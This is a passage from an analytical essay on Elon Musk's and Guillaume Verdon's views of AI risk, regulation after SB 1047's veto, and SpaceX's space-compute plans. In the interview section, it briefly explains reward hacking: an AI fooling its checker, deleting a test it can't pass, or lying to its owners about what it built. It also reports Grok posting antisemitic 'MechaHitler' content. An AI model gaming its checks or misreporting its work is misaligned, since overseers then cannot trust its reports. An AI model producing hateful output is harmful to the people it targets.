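Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Verdon had wanted this result, but Newsom gave different reasons and did not mention back doors or secret government control. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that rules for only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also thought the bill was too strict about harmless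 uses of large models.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. His complaint about smaller models could have justified a much broader law, which Verdon would presumably have liked even less. Instead, in autumn 2025, Newsom signed a narrower Wiener bill, SB 53 (discussed in Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener 2025, *Scaling Laws*). The Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls it a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. The first California law after the veto was therefore not the escalation Verdon feared, although such laws can grow, as OpenAI's 2026 proposal for stricter rules illustrates.

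### Agreement on deregulation after the election

Musk supported Donald Trump's successful presidential campaign that autumn. On 12 November, Fortune (2024) reported that he and the entrepreneur Vivek Ramaswamy would lead a new Department of Government Efficiency, intended to cut the federal bureaucracy. Many investors were delighted. Axios' *Government efficiency, Musk-style* (2024) found that some had long wanted to run government more like a start-up, and that many of Trump's supporters in the industry saw Musk's takeover of Twitter as a model.

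Some of them connected the election with e/acc. Mark Pincus, the founder of the games company Zynga, mentioned effective accelerationism by name in his comments on the result. That was his own interpretation, and Musk had not adopted the label. Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, welcomed the prospect of less red tape. In August Levie had criticised SB 1047, arguing that California should be speeding AI up, so he agreed with Musk about bureaucracy in general but not about the bill.

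A person can consistently think that most regulation does more harm than good and still want rules for a technology that might kill a great many people. But Musk's August post went further by presenting AI rules as an ordinary extension of how governments treat other risky products. That view of regulation is more favourable than one would expect from a man about to lead a campaign against it. Hendrycks had anticipated the political difficulty, telling Semafor before the election that if Trump took a strong stance against AI safety, it might make sense not to ally with him.

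In a December 2024 interview with Reason, Verdon argued for a "Second Amendment for AI". The Second Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right to keep and bear arms, which many of its defenders value as a check on the government. By analogy, people would have a right to own and run powerful AI so that the state and a few large companies could not keep it for themselves. Verdon also argued that open-source AI does not need regulation.

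The analogy explains Verdon's reaction to SB 1047. Someone who sees AI as a citizen's defence against the state will be suspicious of any law that lets the state decide who may have it. But American law does not let private citizens own nuclear weapons, because one owner's mistake could kill too many people. Even if Musk and Verdon agreed on abolishing federal agencies, that would not settle whether the most advanced AI models belong in the same category as nuclear weapons.

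## 2025 and 2026: Musk builds at scale while both sides dispute where he belongs

On 2 April 2025 Musk posted that "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and is then no longer needed. To some readers, Musk sounded as if he expected machines to replace people and did not much mind.

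Arena's *The Silicon Man* compares Musk's 2025 post with one from 3 August 2014, in which he wrote "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" and added that this was, unfortunately, "increasingly probable". In 2025 he repeated the image and the forecast but left out "hope" and "unfortunately". *The Silicon Man* suggests that Musk had spent a decade trying to secure a human future and had given up, though it also finds some awe in the later post.

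The Irish Times' *Elon Musk sees humanity's purpose as a facilitator of superintelligent AI* (2025) was much harsher. It treated the post as a sign of contempt for humanity and linked it to effective accelerationism and Nick Land, though it doubted that Musk had ever read Land. But the post is a forecast, and people can forecast things they dread. Musk also had the idea almost eight years before e/acc existed, and he clearly thought then that it was bad news. The two missing words are weak evidence that he had changed his mind, and his later remarks are better evidence.

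### The launch of Grok 4

At the launch of xAI's Grok 4 model on 9 July 2025, Musk said AI would most likely be good for humanity. Hetzner (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* that Musk had also "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would not be, saying "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." He called the speed of progress "a little terrifying".

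Verdon puts the risk of extinction near zero, so he has no danger to come to terms with. Musk still believed AI was dangerous, but he talked as if he were only watching it develop, even though he was selling it.

The day before xAI launched Grok 4, Grok posted attacks on Jews on X and repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted many of the posts and said it would block hate speech before Grok could publish it. Hetzner concluded that Musk had put speed ahead of safety in trying to overtake OpenAI. At the launch, according to TheWrap's *Musk Debuts New 'Superhuman' Grok 4 AI Update*, Musk said the most important thing was for an AI to be "truth-seeking", and that developers could instil the right values, such as honesty and honour.

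In 2023 Musk feared that an AI taught to be good might flip to the opposite. Scott Alexander noted that this had not happened to ChatGPT. Two years later, Musk's own chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". One episode can't settle which training method is safer, but this one didn't favour Musk's method.

### Musk's view of the danger in 2026

Musk explained himself at greater length in *Elon Musk*, a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel asked why a hostile AI would not follow people to Mars. Arena reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had made the same point to Musk in 2012 and left him speechless. This time Musk replied, "I'm not sure AI is the main risk I'm worried about." He said consciousness was the important thing, and that it would be good if intelligence, "ideally" including human intelligence, spread into the future. Patel asked whether SpaceX's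 mission was therefore for AIs to carry on if something happened to humans. Musk said yes, then added that he was "very pro-human" and wanted to make sure people were "along for the ride".

This is much closer to Larry Page's side of their old quarrel than Musk's account of it suggests. Musk still prefers a future with people in it, which Page reportedly did not think important. But a safety advocate would treat human survival as a requirement, not as something that should "ideally" happen.

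Musk expected AI to exceed the combined intelligence of all humans within five or six years, and human intelligence eventually to make up less than 1 per cent of the total. He thought it foolish to assume that people could control something so much cleverer than themselves. Patel suggested that this made him "in some sense" a doomer, and Musk answered that he was only trying to be realistic. He hoped to give AI good values before it surpassed its makers.

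Musk still relied on an AI's curiosity to keep people safe, and now added that an AI trying to understand the universe would want intelligence to spread. Patel pointed out that humans are curious too but have not tried to expand the territory of chimpanzees. Musk answered that people have at least created protected areas for them. Patel then asked why an AI would find humans more interesting than the many new kinds of robot it could build. Musk said that wiping out humanity would free resources for only a few more robots, and that the AI would lose everything it might have learned from watching people.

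Even so, a small reserve would satisfy the same curiosity. Musk said that his reasoning was probabilistic and that trying was better than not trying.

Patel's most practical objection concerned "reward hacking". Developers train an AI by rewarding it when a checking program reports success, so the AI may learn to fool the checker instead of doing the work, for example by deleting a test it can't pass. Musk replied that reality is the best checker because nobody can fool physics, and a rocket engine designed on false principles will fail. Patel pointed out that an AI could understand physics perfectly and still lie to its owners about what it had built. Musk's better answer was that developers need "debuggers", tools that trace a bad decision back through the model to the stage of training that caused it. He said xAI was working on them and praised Anthropic, a rival founded by people worried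 about AI safety, for its work on the problem.

Critics have attacked xAI's record. Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who had attacked Verdon in 2023, covered the interview in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* and wrote of safety "or the lack thereof" at xAI. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Nathalie Maréchal (2026) wrote that Musk's AI products may be best known for producing sexualised images of millions of women and children without their consent. This is a different kind of harm from extinction, but if a company can't prevent it, there is little reason to trust that company with harder problems.

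In Musk's favour, he has kept warning people about AI. Arena describes him going on a podcast every few months to talk about AI that improves itself beyond human control, and to suggest that governments probably need to coordinate more. An accelerationist would not do this. But his warnings no longer seem to have much effect on how quickly he builds.

### Kardashev in a share prospectus

On 20 May 2026, SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, filed its prospectus for a public sale of shares (Fortune, 2026). In it, the company promises "to harness the Sun to power a truth-seeking artificial intelligence" and says it hopes to propel humanity to "Kardashev Type II status", in which a civilisation uses the whole output of its sun. Henry Farrell (2026) wrote in *What would Muskism be without Musk?* that this was almost certainly the first major prospectus to need a glossary entry for the term. Earlier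 that year, SpaceX had applied to launch a million data-centre satellites, calling them "a first step" towards Type II, as quoted in Jalopnik's *Even SpaceX Doesn't Believe SpaceX's Hype About Space AI And Moon Cities*.

Musk's practical argument for the satellites is about electricity. He told Patel that chip production was growing exponentially while the power supply outside China was almost flat, so companies would soon own chips they could not switch on. He said a solar panel in space produces about five times as much power as one on the ground and needs no batteries because there is no night there. He predicted that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within 36 months.

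Permits were another reason for going to space. xAI had trouble with them in Tennessee, so it built a power plant across the border in Mississippi and ran cables back. Patel suggested that going to space was really a way to avoid regulation. Musk answered that building on land is harder to scale up. Here he does sound like an accelerationist, though he was complaining about permits for power plants, which have little to do with AI safety rules.

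Musk hoped to launch at least 100 gigawatts of AI satellites a year. At his figure of 100 kilowatts per ton, they would weigh a million tons. Patel estimated that launching them would take about 10,000 flights of SpaceX's Starship rocket a year, or more than one an hour. Later, an electromagnetic launcher on the Moon might add a petawatt (10^15 watts) a year.

Even this would hardly begin the journey to Type II. The Sun produces about 3.8 x 10^26 watts. Musk told Patel that a millionth of this would be roughly 100,000 times the electricity the world now generates, give or take a factor of ten, but he was too low by a factor of about a thousand:

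(3.8 x 10^20 watts) / (3.5 x 10^12 watts) ≈ 100 million

A lunar launcher adding a petawatt a year would need 380,000 years to reach that millionth. If humanity's total power use instead grew by 3 per cent a year, it would reach 10^26 watts, the threshold for Type II on Carl Sagan's version of the scale, in about 990 years.

Farrell thinks such a distant goal appears in a document for investors because Musk turns stories about the future into money and political influence in the present. He may be right, but Musk also talks this way when he isn't selling shares, and he could both believe in the goal and use it to gain money and influence.

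The clear resemblance to the first goal of e/acc's founders does not show that Musk took the idea from them. 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Phrase Elon Musk Slipped Into SpaceX's IPO Documents* (2026) explains that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed the scale in 1964. Musk has talked about colonising space for decades and could have come across it almost anywhere.

Musk differs from the e/acc founders on how to climb the scale. They thought it would mean nuclear fission in the short term, while he told Patel that people who talk about small reactors and fusion on Earth should step back and consider how little energy the Earth has compared with the Sun. More importantly, the founders treat energy use as a measure of what is good, whereas SpaceX wants energy to run computers and rockets. The prospectus also describes spreading into space as a safeguard against existential risk, a safety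 advocate's phrase, although Musk has long applied it to asteroids and wars as well as AI.

### What Verdon says of Musk

In July 2026 the physicist Stephen Hsu published *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an interview with Verdon recorded at a Berkeley conference that many doomers attend. Verdon praised Musk, calling his pitch for SpaceX "straight up e/acc gospel". He said that when he arrived in the Bay Area, every AI lab was a doomer lab and xAI did not exist, and that he was glad Musk was now there to bring "balance". He joked that he would move to Mars with Musk if a world government took control of AI.

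This is Verdon's description of Musk, and Musk has not accepted it. Verdon did not mention any conversation with him, and there appears to be no documented exchange between them in 2025 or 2026, whether about Extropic's chips, energy, Grok or regulation. They may well have exchanged posts or messages that nobody reported. As in 2023, Verdon seemed to be observing Musk without dealing with him directly. His description also left out the pause letter and SB 1047, which had been the main evidence against counting Musk as an ally.

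Verdon's main argument in the interview was about "hyperstition", a word from Nick Land's circle for a belief that makes itself come true. He thinks that people who dwell on AI catastrophe make one more likely, as a driver steers towards whatever he is looking at. The argument has some merit, since researchers who investigate dangerous abilities can end up creating them. Verdon also argued that fear of powerful AI had inspired the laboratories now building it, and Musk, whose fears helped to create both OpenAI and xAI, is a good example. But worrying about a danger also leads people to prevent it, as when they install fire alarms. And if fearful talk is harmful, Verdon ought to object to Musk's, since it reaches far more people than any conference in Berkeley.

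Their businesses fit together in an interesting way. Verdon wants to maximise the intelligence of civilisation, which he breaks into two factors:

total intelligence = power used x intelligence per watt

Musk is working on the first factor and Verdon on the second. Verdon says that Extropic's technology could yield 10,000 times more intelligence per watt. If he is right, 10 megawatts of Extropic's chips on the ground would do the work of 100 gigawatts of ordinary chips in orbit. That would greatly weaken Musk's argument that a power shortage means AI must go to space. Verdon would presumably answer that people will always find a use for more intelligence, so civilisation should increase both factors.

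### Too much power, or too little?

Verdon praised Musk but wanted him to have competitors, because there could not be "just like one, one player". This follows from Verdon's idea of an adversarial equilibrium. He told Hsu that the greatest danger was a huge gap in AI capability between one company or country and the rest.

Musk is planning a gap much like that one. He told Patel that within five years SpaceX would probably be launching more AI every year than the total then operating on Earth. If he is right, a single company would own most of the world's computing power, and any competitor would need its own fleet of giant rockets. Verdon recommended that young people join rocket companies, "not necessarily Elon's", but he didn't explain how the others would catch up. Maréchal notes that SpaceX was worth more than $2 trillion in September 2026, three months after its shares began trading.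 Accelerationists who take the equilibrium seriously have as much reason as safety advocates to worry about Musk's forecast.

So far, though, xAI has been behind. Verdon said that Musk had to catch up on algorithms but would manage it "with enough computation". Meanwhile Musk was renting computation out. According to Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to take all 300 megawatts of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre near Memphis and to pay about $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Musk estimates that 300 megawatts can run about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors. Google signed a similar deal for about $920 million a month. Musk acknowledged Anthropic's lead and promised not to sabotage it. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026), he reportedly renamed the engineers' chat "Sell Compute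 Because We Can't Compete" in November.

These deals are awkward for Verdon. In the same interview he accused Anthropic of being obsessed with "singleton AI", a single system more powerful than all the others, and said the company seemed to be on the edge of building one. Yet Musk, whom he praised for restoring balance, was supplying Anthropic with electricity and chips. Selling to several rivals arguably keeps the race close, as adversarial equilibrium requires, but it also makes them all depend on Musk. Safety advocates might prefer that Anthropic, rather than xAI, use Colossus 1, since even Musk has praised Anthropic's work on looking inside AI models. That will be little comfort to those who want everyone to slow down, because the chips run whichever company uses them.

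### An accelerationist, or something else?

Writers who call Musk an accelerationist do not always mean e/acc. Jamie Ranger and Will Ranger, in *Muskian Futurism*, describe a cluster of ideas around him that includes futurism, cyber-libertarianism, white supremacism and self-interest. They call the result "a dangerous technocratic accelerationism", but they mainly discuss Land's older accelerationism. Verdon calls himself "Landian" only in that he regards capitalism as a form of artificial intelligence.

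Ranger and Ranger also argue that when Musk says his technology might destroy civilisation, he is telling investors how powerful it is. The theory is hard to test because it fits optimism and pessimism equally well. It does not explain why Musk was already warning about superintelligence in 2014, when he had no AI laboratory of his own to advertise, or why he supported SB 1047, which could have cost xAI money. It may better explain why he can now call AI terrifying at a product launch without harming sales.

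Maréchal places Musk in what she calls an "AI cult", whose members expect machines to succeed humanity and believe they have a duty to build them quickly. Her evidence includes his phrase "the light of consciousness" and his 2026 prediction at Davos that AI would be smarter than all of humanity combined within five years. But many safety advocates make similar predictions and draw the opposite conclusion. Maréchal borrows a grouping by the researchers Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that also includes effective altruism, the movement e/acc was founded to mock. Because the grouping includes both movements, placing Musk in it doesn't show which side he is on.

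The historian Quinn Slobodian and the technology writer Ben Tarnoff think Musk needs a label of his own. Their 2026 book *Muskism* compares his way of doing business to Henry Ford's. As Farrell summarises it, Musk's companies make as much as possible themselves so that they depend on few suppliers, while governments come to depend on the companies. SpaceX cut the cost of launches and took over the market, and its Starlink satellites became so important to armies that a senior Pentagon official had to plead with Musk to let Ukraine use them. On Chicago Booth's *Capitalisn't* podcast, Slobodian calls the aim "state symbiosis" and contrasts it with the usual picture of billionaires as libertarians who want to escape government.

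Slobodian's account fits Musk's career better than the label "accelerationist" does, because it explains how he can attack bureaucracy while depending on government contracts. It is less useful for judging whether he sincerely fears AI. It also implies that his views are further from Verdon's than Verdon's praise suggests. Verdon told Hsu that AI laboratories and the state should remain separate, because merging them could lead to war between countries that each have one all-powerful AI. If Slobodian is right, Musk is building the kind of company that makes such a merger easy.
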